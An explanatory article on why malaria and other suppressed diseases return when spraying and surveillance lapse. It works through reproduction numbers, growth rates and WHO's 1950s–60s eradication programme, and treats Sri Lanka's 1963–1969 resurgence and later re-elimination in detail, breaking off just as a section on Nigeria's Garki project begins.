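# How suppressed diseases return when control programmes relax surveillance

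## How a disease is held down and how it grows back

Sri Lanka nearly eliminated malaria, a parasitic disease spread by mosquitoes, by spraying the walls of houses with the insecticide DDT. It recorded 17 cases in 1963, stopped spraying in 1964, and recorded 538,000 cases in 1969. Yaws (a bacterial disease of the skin and bones), sleeping sickness (a parasitic infection carried by tsetse flies) and tuberculosis have returned in much the same way. A campaign brought the disease close to zero, treatment or the search for cases was cut, and after a delay the number of cases rose.

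The World Health Organization's current glossary of malaria terms (WHO, 2025) defines control as reducing disease to a locally acceptable level, elimination as ending local transmission in a defined area, and eradication as permanently reducing malaria to zero worldwide. Only eradication allows control measures to stop. A country with malaria under control has to keep up its measures to hold it there, and a country that has eliminated malaria still has to prevent transmission from re-establishing itself. Campaigners of the 1950s and 1960s spoke of "eradicating" malaria from a single country, so *Measuring malaria endemicity from intense to interrupted transmission* (Hay, Smith and Snow, 2008) puts the old usage in inverted commas.

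### R0 and Rc

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of new cases that one case causes in a place with no control measures and no immunity. The controlled reproduction number, Rc, is the same average with control measures in force. With every round of transmission, cases halve if Rc is 0.5, so the disease dies out, and grow by half if Rc is 1.5.

*A sticky situation* (Smith, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) treats malaria's R0 as proportional to V0 × D0. V0 is the capacity of the local mosquitoes to transmit the parasite without control measures, and D0 is the infectiousness of a person with neither immunity nor drugs. With spraying and treatment, the smaller values Vc and Dc apply instead, and their product gives Rc. V0 itself does not change, because the marshes, climate and mosquito species are the same.

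Spraying lowers Rc so steeply because a mosquito that drinks infected blood cannot pass the parasite on until it has developed inside her, and few mosquitoes live that long once the walls are sprayed. *Quantitative, model-based estimates of variability in the generation and serial intervals* (Huber, Johnston and colleagues, 2016) uses average development times of 9 to 12 days for four sites in Nigeria, Tanzania and Papua New Guinea, where between 6% and 17% of mosquitoes died each day. If 10% die each day and the parasite needs 11 days, 0.9 to the power 11, or 31%, of the mosquitoes live long enough to pass it on. If DDT on the walls raised the daily death rate to 40%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the share would fall to 0.6 to the power 11, or about 0.4%, which is more than eighty times lower. Killing half the larvae in the ponds would only halve transmission. The malariologist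 George Macdonald built this reasoning into a mathematical model in the 1950s, and it became one of the arguments for a worldwide spraying campaign.

The effect reverses just as steeply. DDT on a wall lasts for six months to a year. If nobody renews it, the mosquitoes' daily death rate goes back to 10%, and about a third of them again live long enough to infect somebody.

Most campaigns lower Rc but not R0. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) describes how, without active suppression, malaria returns to the prevalence that R0 determines. R0 can also fall as people drain land, build better houses or move to cities, but this usually takes decades and is seldom due to the campaign. In most places, a government that stops spraying after five successful years faces the same R0 it started with.

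Cohen and colleagues define a resurgence as an increasing trend in malaria incidence or prevalence that comes after control efforts had suppressed the disease and lasts longer than a single year or transmission season. They use rebound for a hypothetical overshoot past the old level in a population that has lost its immunity. For example, if half the people in a district carried parasites before a campaign, a return to half after it ends is a resurgence, while a rise to 70% is both a resurgence and a rebound. WHO's glossary now defines rebound more narrowly, as the extra infections among people whose temporary protection (from a course of preventive drugs, for instance) has run out, compared with people of the same age who never had it.

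### How fast the cases grow

R0 and Rc measure growth per round of transmission and contain no clock. The clock is the generation time, the average interval between one case and the cases it causes. After one generation, cases(0) have become cases(0) × Rc. After two they have become cases(0) × Rc², and a period of t days holds t divided by the generation time such rounds. So

cases(t) = cases(0) × Rc^(t / generation time)

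where "cases" means new cases per generation. The doubling time is the value of t at which the multiplier reaches 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

doubling time = generation time × ln 2 / ln Rc

With an Rc of 1.5 and a generation time of 60 days, the doubling time is 60 × 0.693 / 0.405, or about 103 days. The table starts with 10 cases in an imaginary country of ten million people and follows them for four years, adding up the generations to get yearly totals.

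| Time since transmission returned | New cases per 60 days | Total for the year just ended | Yearly total per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | – | – |
| 1 year | 118 | about 270 | 0.03 |
| 2 years | 1,390 | about 3,100 | 0.3 |
| 3 years | 16,400 | about 37,000 | 3.7 |
| 4 years | 193,000 | about 435,000 | 43 |

Cases multiply by the same factor every year, a little under 12, so the number added keeps rising. The first doubling adds ten cases, spread over more than three months and perhaps over several provinces. A health ministry could put that down to chance, travellers or a wet spring, and would often be right. The last doubling before the fourth anniversary adds some 96,000. For most of the first two years nothing in the monthly returns looks like an epidemic, although cases are already growing at the same rate as they will later. Each year of detection delay, the time between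 the return of transmission and an effective response, therefore leaves the programme with about twelve times as many cases to deal with.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Huber and colleagues put the mean generation interval of *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, at 49 days when the first patient is treated and 102 days when the patient is not, since an untreated person can go on infecting mosquitoes for months. With an Rc of 1.5, the shorter interval turns 10 cases into more than 1.7 million per generation after four years, and the longer one turns them into roughly 3,300. Treatment also lowers Rc, because it shortens the time a patient is infectious, so this comparison does not mean that treatment speeds malaria up. Sixty days lies between the two intervals, nearer the treated one, and is no more than a reasonable value for a place with some clinics.

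The equation, which *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* uses for two mosquito-borne viruses in the Netherlands, also makes the simplifying assumption that every generation interval equals the mean. Real intervals vary a great deal (Huber and colleagues give 43 to 219 days for the middle 90% of untreated infections). For a given mean and a given Rc above 1, this variation makes growth somewhat faster, because the quick transmissions start their own chains early. Rc also rises with the rains and may drop below 1 in the dry months, so a real curve climbs in steps, and the pauses between them are easy to mistake for successful control.

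Growth at this pace cannot last, because two more years of it would bring new cases to 27 million per 60 days in a country of ten million. The formula treats each infectious bite as a new case, which stops being true once many of the people bitten already carry the parasite or have some immunity to it. The number of new cases per case is roughly Rc times the share of people still susceptible, so growth halts when that share has fallen to 1/Rc, which is two-thirds in the example. Malaria infection does not give lasting protection, so people keep catching the disease, and it settles at a level where new infections balance recoveries.

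### Four ways back

A suppressed disease can grow back only if there is an infection to start from and Rc, the average number of people each case infects while control measures are in place, is above 1. Infections can survive locally or arrive from outside. Rc can rise because mosquito numbers recover or because people lose their immunity. A programme relies on surveillance to guard against all of these. Surveillance is the routine finding, testing, reporting and follow-up of cases. Passive case-finding records people who fall ill and come to a clinic, and active case-finding sends staff out to test people at home.

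When reported cases approach zero, a reservoir of infection remains in people who do not feel ill. *Plasmodium vivax*, a common malaria parasite, has a dormant form that stays in the liver for three weeks to a year, and in rare cases longer, before it causes a new attack. Even if transmission stops completely, the reservoir takes years to drain. According to Hay and colleagues, malariologists took transmission to be fully interrupted if the share of people with parasites in their blood fell each year to 16% or less of the previous year's figure. At 16% a year, if 2% of ten million people are infected, the 200,000 infections fall to 32,000 after one year, about 5,100 after two and about 800 after three, even if nothing goes wrong. Clinics will miss most of these people because they have no reason to visit one. Active testing finds those with parasites in the blood, but a blood test cannot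 detect parasites that are still in the liver, so the programme has to follow up old vivax patients and give them drugs that also kill the liver stage.

**Importation.** Infected travellers, workers, refugees and soldiers bring parasites into cleared areas, and sometimes infected mosquitoes do too. Researchers believe that mosquitoes crossing the Demilitarized Zone from the north restarted malaria in South Korea 14 years after elimination, as Cohen and colleagues report. How much harm an imported case does depends on Rc. While Rc is below 1, each imported case leads on average to Rc / (1 − Rc) further cases, which is one at an Rc of 0.5 and nine at 0.9. Above 1, the expected number has no limit. Surveillance staff question each patient to learn whether the infection was acquired abroad, was caught locally from an imported case, or came from neither source. The last kind is the worrying one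 because it means that the disease has been spreading undetected. WHO's minimum indication that transmission may have been re-established is three or more cases of this last kind, of the same species and in the same place, in each of three consecutive years. That may do for a formal verdict, but it is far too slow for an alarm, since in the worked example 10 cases grow to 16,400 in three years.

**Recovering vectors.** A vector is an animal that carries an infection from one host to another. Malaria's vector is the *Anopheles* mosquito. Spraying reduces the number of mosquitoes and shortens the lives of the survivors, but both effects end soon after the insecticide wears off. In Yaoundé, Cameroon, where pilot spraying began in 1954, the mosquitoes recovered completely after it stopped in 1960, and malaria then increased. Case-finding can reveal such a recovery only after the mosquitoes have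 infected people. To detect it earlier, entomologists must catch, count and dissect mosquitoes. Programmes have often lacked this kind of surveillance, and a ministry that has just saved money on spraying has little reason to start funding it.

**Waning immunity.** People who catch malaria repeatedly acquire partial immunity, which makes them less ill and less infectious. This immunity fades over years without exposure. Smith and colleagues therefore distinguish the reproduction number under control with immunity from the same number without it. They warn that where the number without immunity is above 1, endemic malaria can return once immunity has waned. For example, a programme's nets and drugs might hold the reproduction number at 0.8 while adults are still partly immune, so cases fall every year. A decade later, with the same nets and drugs, the number might have risen to 1.2. Surveillance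 cannot restore immunity, and the loss doesn't show in case counts until cases rise. However, people without immunity usually get a fever when they catch malaria and go to a clinic, so passive case-finding detects a larger share of infections than it did when many people carried parasites without symptoms.

### The Global Malaria Eradication Programme, 1955 to 1969

The campaign that made malaria resurgence a worldwide issue began in Mexico in 1955, when the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, voted to eradicate the disease. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) covers its history. DDT had cleared malaria from some areas, and in some of them the disease had not returned after spraying ended. But mosquitoes in Greece had become resistant to DDT by 1951, so advocates of eradication argued that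 the world should use the insecticide before it stopped working. Critics doubted that vast areas without roads or public health services could manage such a campaign, and they worried that people would lose their immunity while protected and be vulnerable if the protection lapsed. It was also clear from the start that nobody knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa.

The malariologist Mark Boyd wrote in 1939 that "malaria control should not be a campaign, it should be a policy". The WHO Expert Committee on Malaria, which designed the eradication programme in 1956, instead defined eradication as a campaign limited in time and so perfect that transmission would not resume when it ended. Each country was to pass through four phases.

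| Phase | Work | Planned length | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparatory | Surveys of infection and of the houses to spray | 1 to 2 years | Eradication looks feasible |
| Attack | Insecticide on the walls of every house | 3 to 4 years | Yearly cases below a fixed threshold |
| Consolidation | General spraying stops; staff hunt and treat the remaining cases | About 3 years, often longer | Three years without local transmission |
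| Maintenance | Ordinary health services watch for new cases | Open-ended | – |

The attack phase had to last long enough to interrupt transmission and let the remaining infections die out. Hay and colleagues estimate 1 to 1.5 years to interrupt transmission, then another 1 to 1.5 years for the falciparum reservoir to die out, or 2 to 2.5 years for vivax. The phase also had to be short, because malariologists expected mosquitoes to become resistant to insecticides after three or four years of use.

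Malaria eradication programmes were vulnerable when they moved from attack to consolidation. Spraying stopped, so Rc was bound to rise, and preventing a resurgence depended entirely on finding cases. By then, the usual surveys, which tested blood from a sample of the population, were no longer reliable. *Problems of epidemiology in malaria eradication* (Yekutiel, 1960) described the classical methods as inadequate for a disappearing disease, at a time when a growing number of programmes were near or in consolidation. If one person in 10,000 carries the parasite, a survey of 3,000 people has a 74% chance of finding no infections, and a sample of about 30,000 is needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

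The Expert Committee had at first given only general advice. Its sixth report proposed house-to-house visits together with reports from official and unofficial health services, with the search to intensify as cases fell to "manageable proportions". Campaign managers found this too vague and asked for figures. The committee supplied them in its eighth and tenth reports, of 1961 and 1964:

- an annual parasite incidence (cases found per 1,000 people per year) below 0.5, which the tenth report tightened to 0.1;
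- blood tests on more than 10% of the population of the malarious areas each year;
- fewer than 5% of the blood slides positive.

According to Hay and colleagues, the committee tightened the incidence limit because national programmes had often overestimated how complete their surveillance was, and outbreaks were common where spraying had stopped at the older level. The 5% limit on positive slides excluded almost no programmes that the incidence limit did not already exclude. Annual parasite incidence equals the percentage of people tested times the percentage of slides positive, divided by ten. A programme that tested the minimum 10% of its people and found 5% of slides positive would therefore have an incidence of 5 per 1,000, fifty times the tighter limit. To meet that limit at the same level of testing, it could have no more than one positive slide in a thousand.

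A more serious problem is that the incidence figure counts only the cases a programme finds. A team that tests fewer people finds fewer cases and moves closer to meeting the threshold, and the 10% minimum was the only safeguard against this. In the imaginary country of ten million, the first year of renewed growth produces 0.03 cases per 1,000, well under either limit even if staff detect every case. The second year produces 0.3, which would have passed under the eighth report, and also under the tenth if staff found only one case in four. A country could therefore meet the figures for stopping spraying two years into an epidemic.

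The committee insisted that programmes be guided by experience and by the capacity of local services, but managers treated the figures as rules and moved from phase to phase when they reached them. Nájera and colleagues, whose first author had worked at WHO, trace the deeper problem to a lack of knowledge about surveillance, for which the figures were a substitute. By the mid-1950s there was wide experience of spraying DDT, but nobody had a clear idea of how to organise a surveillance system that could detect the last cases. By 1962 WHO had recognised that consolidation needed a working health service, and had set up a "pre-eradication programme", mainly for Africa, to build one. There was no model of the minimum such a service required. In 1963 the United States, which had provided more than 85% of WHO's special malaria fund, stopped contributing.

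During maintenance, whether a cleared area stayed free of malaria depended on how readily its mosquitoes could transmit the disease, which the programme called receptivity, and how many infections came in from outside, which it called vulnerability. Hay and colleagues point out that the programme's guidance never stated explicitly how to measure either.

As more areas went back from the consolidation phase of malaria eradication to the attack phase, the World Health Assembly asked for a review of the strategy in 1967. In 1969 it accepted that some countries could not eradicate malaria in the short term and should control it with the means they had. By then the epidemic had struck Sri Lanka, which had until recently been a model for training malariologists. The surveillance service there had not responded to four years of clear deterioration.

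## Malaria in Sri Lanka, 1963 to 2026

Sri Lanka (Ceylon until 1972) was an unusually good place to try to eliminate malaria. One mosquito, *Anopheles culicifacies*, transmitted nearly all of the island's malaria. It bites cattle more readily than people and rests on the walls of houses after feeding, where DDT could kill it. The sea made it hard for mosquitoes to return from elsewhere. Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth (2014), in *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka*, also credit the post office, which delivered across the island within 24 hours, so a blood slide from a remote clinic could reach the central laboratory the next day.

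The same mosquito made the island prone to epidemics because it breeds in clear, still or slow-moving water. In the dry zone, which covers the north, east and south-east, rain creates such pools, and malaria was always present. In the wet south-west, rivers usually flush the larvae away, but in a drought they shrink to rows of pools, and malaria spreads among people who have little immunity. Epidemics came every three to five years.

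The worst epidemic began in 1934, after a long nationwide drought. Wijesundere and Ramasamy (2017), in *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka*, report that plantation workers who had lost their jobs in the economic depression moved to the dry zone, caught malaria there and carried it home. About 80,000 people died. In the North Central Province, infant mortality reached 481 per 1,000 live births in 1935. Nobody knows how many people fell ill. *Sri Lanka free of malaria* (WHO, 2017) gives 1.5 million. *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño* (Zubair, Galappaththy and colleagues, 2008) gives three million, or 60% of the population. *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka* (Abeyasinghe, Galappaththy and colleagues, 2012) gives 5.5 million cases, more than one per inhabitant. Some Sri Lankan totals count positive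 blood slides and others estimate everyone who fell ill, and the two can differ several-fold.

DDT spraying began as a trial in the Kekirawa area in November 1945 and covered the country by 1947, according to Wisden, Hewadikaram and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases*. Yearly cases fell from 413 per 1,000 people in 1946 to 11 per 1,000 in 1953. In 1954 the malaria service first tried to save money by cutting spraying, because cases were falling. Malaria began to rise, and the teams quickly resumed spraying. A similar pattern followed in the 1960s, but without the quick response.

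The eradication programme began in 1958 and skipped the preparatory phase because malaria was already low and an organisation was already in place. The dry zone went straight into the attack phase, with full spraying. The other zones, where staff could find no active transmission, went into consolidation without it. Reporting cases became a legal duty. In May 1960 staff tested a fifth of the island's infants and found no parasites. An infection in an infant has to be recent, so this was a good test for recent transmission, but it could not reveal old infections in adults, such as dormant vivax parasites in the liver. In 1963 the programme recorded 17 cases, 11 from abroad and six local.

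### When the spraying stopped

Karunaweera and colleagues write that spraying ended in April 1963 throughout the country, except for a barrier around jungle areas. New cases appeared within months, and teams sprayed the affected places again. Wisden and colleagues date the end of spraying to 1964. Wijesundere and Ramasamy write that in 1964 the authorities disbanded many of the spraying teams and began the consolidation phase. These accounts are consistent if general spraying ended in April 1963, local spraying continued for a while, and the spraying organisation was largely gone by the end of 1964.

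DDT sprayed in houses shortly before April 1963 wore off between late 1963 and the spring of 1964. Reapplying it was then hard because the spraying teams were gone.

The April date also means officials cannot have based their decision on the famous 17 cases, which were the total for the whole year. They must have relied on earlier years, when cases were also very low. *Historic Deltoid* (2018), a repost of an old blog argument about DDT between Tim Lambert and Indur Goklany, includes a 1971 press report in which WHO put the number of cases in 1961 at 110.

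### From 17 cases to 538,000

Karunaweera and colleagues and Zubair and colleagues both give totals for 1963 and 1969 and plot the years between as a curve. Wisden and colleagues, among others, add details about the sequence of events.

| Year | Cases | Control measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 17, six of them local | General spraying ends in April; local spraying resumes within months |
| 1964 | Small outbreaks reappear | Many spraying teams disband; consolidation begins |
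| 1965–66 | Gradual rise | Case-finding, with little spraying |
| 1967 | 800 in July to September alone | No general spraying |
| 1968 | Epidemic in all the formerly malarious areas | Return to the attack phase and full DDT spraying |
| 1969 | About 538,000 registered | Spraying continues; first reports of DDT resistance |

Annual malaria cases rose about 31,600-fold, from 17 in 1963 to 538,000 in 1969, an average doubling time of about 4.8 months. Growth sped up over that period. The 800 cases from July to September 1967 correspond to an annual rate of about 3,200. Cases took about four years to reach that rate, doubling every six and a half months, and then less than two years to reach the 1969 level, doubling every three months. If the epidemic had already reached its full size by the middle of 1968, which is quite possible given how widespread it was that year, the doubling time after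 the third quarter of 1967 was closer to six weeks.

With a generation time of 60 days, a doubling time of six and a half months implies an Rc of about 1.2, three months implies about 1.6, and six weeks implies about 2.6. The epidemic's growth rate therefore probably rose in 1967, so exponential growth at a constant rate doesn't fully explain the steep end of the curve. Better detection could explain part of this increase, because clinics record more cases once doctors expect malaria.

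Undercounting also distorts the average doubling time over the six years if staff missed a different share of infections in 1963 than in 1969. They very likely missed a larger share in 1963, because the remaining infections were in forest clearings far from any clinic, in adults whose partial immunity kept them from feeling ill, and in the livers of former vivax patients. If staff found one infection in ten in 1963 and one in two in 1969, the true increase was about 6,300-fold and the average doubling time was 5.7 months instead of 4.8. Starting from only the six local cases reported in 1963 shortens the 4.8-month estimate to 4.4. An average of four to six months seems a fair summary of the whole period, but it can't be used to predict growth in the final year.

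The size of the epidemic is also disputed. There were 538,000 registered cases in 1969 (537,700 in some sources), while Abeyasinghe and colleagues estimate 1.5 million for 1967 and 1968 together. These figures could both be right, since they cover different years and count different things. A third figure, 2.5 million for 1968 and 1969 combined, comes from the WHO report in the 1971 press article. Goklany used it for 1969 alone, and Lambert replied that the press figure itself was wrong. If nearly all of the 1.5 million fell ill in 1968, a two-year total of 2.5 million would leave a million for 1969, about twice the registered number. That is plausible for a service that could not keep up with its slides, but it is only a guess, and the press article describes the 2.5 million as reported cases, which does not fit the registered total.

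The epidemic killed few people. Wisden and colleagues report 58 deaths in total, and Wijesundere and Ramasamy report five in 1969. Almost all infections were *Plasmodium vivax*, which kills far less often than *P. falciparum*, and government clinics gave out the drug chloroquine for free.

### Why it came back

Karunaweera and colleagues consider the exact reason for the failure unclear. Few documents from the period remain, and nobody kept parasite or mosquito samples that a laboratory could analyse today. Still, the order of events helps in weighing the possible causes.

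The end of spraying was most likely the main cause of the resurgence. Zubair and colleagues list the island's epidemics since 1877. Ten began between 1906 and 1945, and the next began in 1967. The weather must have favoured malaria several times in the 21 years between, but no epidemic followed. When spraying stopped, both mosquitoes and cases increased. The cut in spraying in 1954 had led to smaller increases in both. Rivers, climate and housing had changed little since DDT was introduced, so R0 was presumably about the same as before.

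Malaria's return also required a remaining source of infection. WHO's case study points to scattered foci in jungle areas, where surveillance was insufficient. Wisden and colleagues describe outbreaks of falciparum malaria and of a third species, *P. malariae*, in the first years after 1964. The cases of 1967, however, were mostly vivax and occurred in new development projects and farming settlements. They conclude that there had been an undetected reservoir of vivax infection. By WHO's count, vivax caused 99.9% of the infections in the epidemic. Its dominance makes sense because it has a dormant liver stage.

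Malaria in a remote area becomes a national epidemic only if people carry the infection out. In 1967 the gem fields at Elahera and the pilgrimage centre of Kataragama drew people from all over the island. Miners slept in shelters beside abandoned pits, which filled with water and bred mosquitoes. Other people cleared plots deep in the forest for slash-and-burn farming. Infected visitors then went home and started outbreaks elsewhere. A magazine reported the connection in February 1968 under the headline *Malaria Returns to Ceylon Amid Gem Strike*.

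Drought probably explains the timing of the explosion in cases. Rainfall was low and temperatures were high in late 1967 and 1968, as they had been before earlier epidemics. But cases had already been rising for years, so the drought only sped up malaria's return. The drought may account for much of the apparent rise in Rc from 1.2 to 1.6 or more.

El Niño, the periodic warming of the eastern Pacific, would not have helped forecast the resurgence. Zubair and colleagues find that between 1870 and 1927 epidemics occurred in seven of 16 El Niño years and two of 42 others. After 1928 the association broke down, probably because El Niño no longer affected Sri Lankan rainfall in the same way. Local rain gauges would have been more useful, because a study of 1901 to 1934 had already linked a dry January to May with epidemics the following summer.

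Lack of money affected both the withdrawal and the response. Abeyasinghe and colleagues report that funding fell along with spraying and surveillance after 1963. The shortage had its clearest effect later, when programme staff knew they had to spray but could not. In a 1988 textbook chapter quoted at length in *Historic Deltoid*, Gramiccia and Beales wrote that there was no reserve of insecticide, and that administrative and financial difficulties prevented the programme from buying any. When donors supplied some, the same difficulties prevented it from hiring temporary squads to spray it.

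### The claims about DDT

The timing of malaria's return to Sri Lanka does not fit two explanations given in political arguments about DDT. One popular explanation is that environmentalists had the insecticide banned, and another is that mosquitoes had become resistant to it.

Malariologists stopped the spraying because they thought they had beaten the disease, and cases had become so few that the rules for eradication called for it. Sri Lanka resumed using DDT in 1968 and continued until 1976, which a ban would have prevented. People who cite the island as proof that ending DDT spraying can bring malaria back are right on that point.

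Wisden and colleagues report that the Anti-Malaria Campaign, the government's malaria service, tested mosquitoes in 1967 and 1968 and found DDT still effective. Four centres found varying degrees of resistance at the start of 1969, when the epidemic was near its peak. The earlier tests may have missed some resistance, but it could hardly explain a rise in malaria that began in places where nobody was spraying. Fear of resistance may have contributed more. *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria* (Nasir, Amarasekara and colleagues, 2020) gives the wish to prevent resistance as the reason for stopping spraying, which agrees with WHO's doctrine that the attack phase had to be short.

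DDT resistance became important in the second wave. Cases fell after 1969 but rose again between 1972 and 1975, and Gramiccia and Beales name resistance as the main reason. Sri Lanka then switched to malathion, a more expensive insecticide, first in the areas with falciparum malaria and from 1977 everywhere. Cases dropped to about a tenth within a few years. This drop shows that house spraying worked again once the mosquitoes were susceptible to the insecticide, though Lambert used it to argue instead that the island did better without DDT.

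### The slow response

Nájera and colleagues point out that the surveillance system failed to react to the deterioration of 1963 to 1967 and made no use of 30 years of accumulated knowledge about the timing of epidemics. Staff did see cases and respond to them with the local spraying that resumed in 1963, but they missed, or could not act on, the trend across the island.

Gramiccia and Beales report that health institutions took comparatively few blood smears, and that the slides piled up unread in the laboratories. This backlog cancelled the benefit of the fast postal service that delivered them. An untreated patient infects others, on average, within a little over three months, so by the time a slide that has waited that long is read, the people the patient infected are already ill.

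The detection delay, from the first new cases in 1963 to the return of full spraying in 1968, was about five years, and the last year was by far the most damaging. In the summer of 1967 the programme was finding about nine cases a day, or 800 in three months, few enough for staff to visit every patient's home. In 1969 it registered nearly 1,500 a day. Sri Lanka had some eleven million people, so the 1967 cases came to an annual rate of about 0.3 per 1,000. That was above WHO's 1964 limit for ending general spraying but below the older limit of 0.5, so a manager using the older handbook would have seen nothing in September 1967 that called for a return to the attack phase.

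### Fifty years of epidemics

In 1968 the programme sprayed all houses in the malarious areas again and in some places gave everyone drugs that clear the parasite from the liver as well as the blood. This contained the epidemic but did not bring cases back down to near the 17 recorded in 1963. In 1972 the government gave up eradication in favour of control. *Technical and operational underpinnings of malaria elimination from Sri Lanka* describes epidemics about every ten years in the following decades, on top of the yearly malaria seasons.

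| Epidemic | Registered cases | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 400,700 | Mosquitoes resistant to DDT |
| 1983 | 127,000 | Poor-quality malathion spraying, poor rains |
| 1987 | 687,599 | Resettlement, malathion shortage, drug resistance |
| 1991–92 | 400,000 | Civil war; malathion resistance reported by 1992 |
| 1999 | 264,549 | Transmission mainly in the war-affected north |

The largest of these, in 1987, had more registered cases than the epidemic of 1969. Wijesundere and Ramasamy trace it partly to the Mahaweli scheme, which dammed the island's longest river and moved families from the malaria-free hills to new farmland in the dry zone. The settlers had no immunity, so they had very high numbers of blood parasites and infected more mosquitoes. In the same period a fire destroyed much of the country's malathion, thieves took some of the rest for use on crops, and many householders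 refused to have their walls sprayed because of the smell. Falciparum malaria, which chloroquine no longer reliably cured, rose from 2.5% of cases to 27% in three years. Spraying continued this time, but it became patchy while the population most at risk was growing, which was enough to cause an epidemic.

Civil war between the government and Tamil separatists, from 1983 to 2009, disrupted spraying and clinics in the north and east, but the final decline in malaria began during the war. Cases fell from 264,549 in 1999 to 198 in 2007, halving about every nine months. This decline was roughly half as fast as the growth in the 1960s, and it required continuous work. An army hospital in Anuradhapura reported the last local case in October 2012. WHO certified the country as malaria-free in September 2016, 53 years after annual cases fell to 17.

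### What the second elimination did differently

According to Nasir and colleagues, the first campaign relied mainly on intensive spraying and passive case-finding, though it also used some active case-finding in its early years, when "vigilance units" went out to look for infections. By the second campaign, active case-finding was routine. From 1997, with money from the World Bank, staff visited high-risk communities, screened people for fever and took blood from those who might carry parasites without symptoms. Mobile clinics did the same in areas with no health service. Clinics elsewhere continued to test people who came in with fever, and a national quality-control system checked the laboratories.

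In 1996 the Anti-Malaria Campaign stopped trying to spray everywhere and concentrated on places with current transmission, nearby breeding sites or drug-resistant parasites. Districts rotated insecticides to delay resistance. Spraying now depended on surveillance, because choosing the right villages required recent data on cases and mosquitoes. The sprayed area shrank as transmission did, and teams went to new places when cases appeared there. Protection therefore did not end on a single date across the island.

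Staff investigated and classified each case. In 2012, they counted 23 local cases, three of which were relapses from old vivax infections. The distinction matters for the response because a relapse shows that earlier treatment failed to clear the parasite from the liver, while a new infection shows that mosquitoes are transmitting malaria. Patients had to take primaquine for 14 days to clear the liver stage, and Karunaweera and colleagues describe continuing difficulty in getting every patient to finish the course.

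Malaria last persisted in places like those where it had survived in 1963. Between 2008 and 2011, soldiers accounted for 66% to 88% of cases each year, and the persistent foci were mostly in army camps near forests. Troops who had caught malaria in the north brought it to camps around Yala National Park in the south-east, and 137 cases followed between 2009 and 2011. In 1967, infected people travelling through Kataragama, near Yala, had helped spread malaria across the island. This time the outbreak stayed in and around the camps. The campaign worked well with the army and knew who the patients were and where they had been.

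It is hard to say how much of the success was due to surveillance. Abeyasinghe and colleagues interviewed 33 people, all from the public sector, and compared records from districts inside and outside the war zone. They found that the war districts often had higher coverage with nets and spraying, which helps explain how malaria could fall there. But new insecticides, treated nets, a change of drugs for falciparum malaria and a ceasefire from 2002 all came in the same years. Nasir and colleagues also credit economic development, which replaced many of the thatched mud houses where mosquitoes sheltered. If they are right, R0 itself fell, and the island is somewhat safer now than in 1963 for reasons unrelated to surveillance.

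The second elimination differs most clearly from the first in that Sri Lanka has since kept the Anti-Malaria Campaign as a specialised organisation, with its own regional officers, laboratories and mosquito collectors, alongside the clinics that see most patients first. Under the WHO plan of the 1950s, the ordinary health services took over cleared areas.

### Staying free

Sri Lanka still has the mosquito *An. culicifacies* and a climate that suits malaria, so the disease could spread again in much of the dry zone. Infected people keep arriving, mainly from India and Africa. They include migrant workers, pilgrims, fishermen, asylum seekers and soldiers returning from United Nations missions. There were 95 imported cases in 2013, 49 in 2014 and 36 in 2015.

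The campaign aims to register each case on the first day, investigate it on the second and begin its response on the third. China's better-known version allows one, three and seven days. The response can include testing the people around the patient, trapping mosquitoes nearby and, if necessary, spraying. Citizens who travel to countries with malaria get free preventive drugs. In the first three years after elimination, clinics and mobile teams tested the blood of about 5% of the population each year, and in 2015 the campaign distributed more than 100,000 treated nets.

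According to WHO, none of the 180 imported cases of 2013 to 2015 led to a secondary case. Assuming that staff would have found any secondary cases, the average was statistically unlikely to be more than one per 60 imported cases. But most of these patients were in areas where the mosquitoes transmit malaria poorly or not at all, so the result is good evidence about the speed of treatment and follow-up, and weaker evidence about what would happen if an infected worker spent some weeks undetected in a dry-zone village. In its case study, WHO gives the same warning about new development projects and about tourists, who tend to visit the dry zone.

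By April 2026 Sri Lanka had been without local transmission for fourteen years, according to WHO's *Driven to End Malaria* (2026). The risks WHO lists are imported cases, the mosquitoes that carry malaria and doctors' declining familiarity with the disease. Doctors become less familiar with malaria the longer the country goes without it, and many younger Sri Lankan doctors have never seen a case. This weakens passive case-finding, which depends on doctors considering malaria when a patient has a fever. Nasir and colleagues add a new vector to these risks, *Anopheles stephensi*, which has reached Mannar district from India and breeds in wells and water tanks in towns. A programme that monitors only rivers and rice fields could miss it.

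Attention and money are again moving to other diseases, as they did in the 1960s. In 2018 Sri Lanka had 51,659 cases of dengue, a viral disease spread by different mosquitoes. Regional Malaria Officers are supposed to respond to an imported malaria case within three days, but they are also responsible for dengue control in their districts.

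## Malaria in African trial areas and Zanzibar after spraying stopped

In Sri Lanka, drought, migration and the end of spraying came within a few years of each other, and nobody measured how many people carried the parasite. Trials in tropical Africa were closer to an experiment because researchers sprayed a limited area, stopped at a known time, and in the best trial tested people's blood before and afterwards. They mainly measured prevalence, the share of people with parasites in their blood on the day of the test, which does not depend on who goes to a clinic.

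WHO had left tropical Africa out of its eradication programme, but health services there tried spraying in more than 20 pilot projects during the 1950s and early 1960s. Spraying worked well in forests and highlands but poorly in the dry lowland savanna. Around Bobo-Dioulasso, in what is now Burkina Faso, infection was about as common in sprayed villages as in unsprayed ones. Molineaux and Gramiccia (1980), in *The Garki Project*, describe a sense of defeatism after these failures, which nobody had measured closely enough to explain. WHO and the Nigerian government therefore chose Garki, a savanna district in northern Nigeria, for a research project that ran from 1969 to 1976.

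### The Garki project

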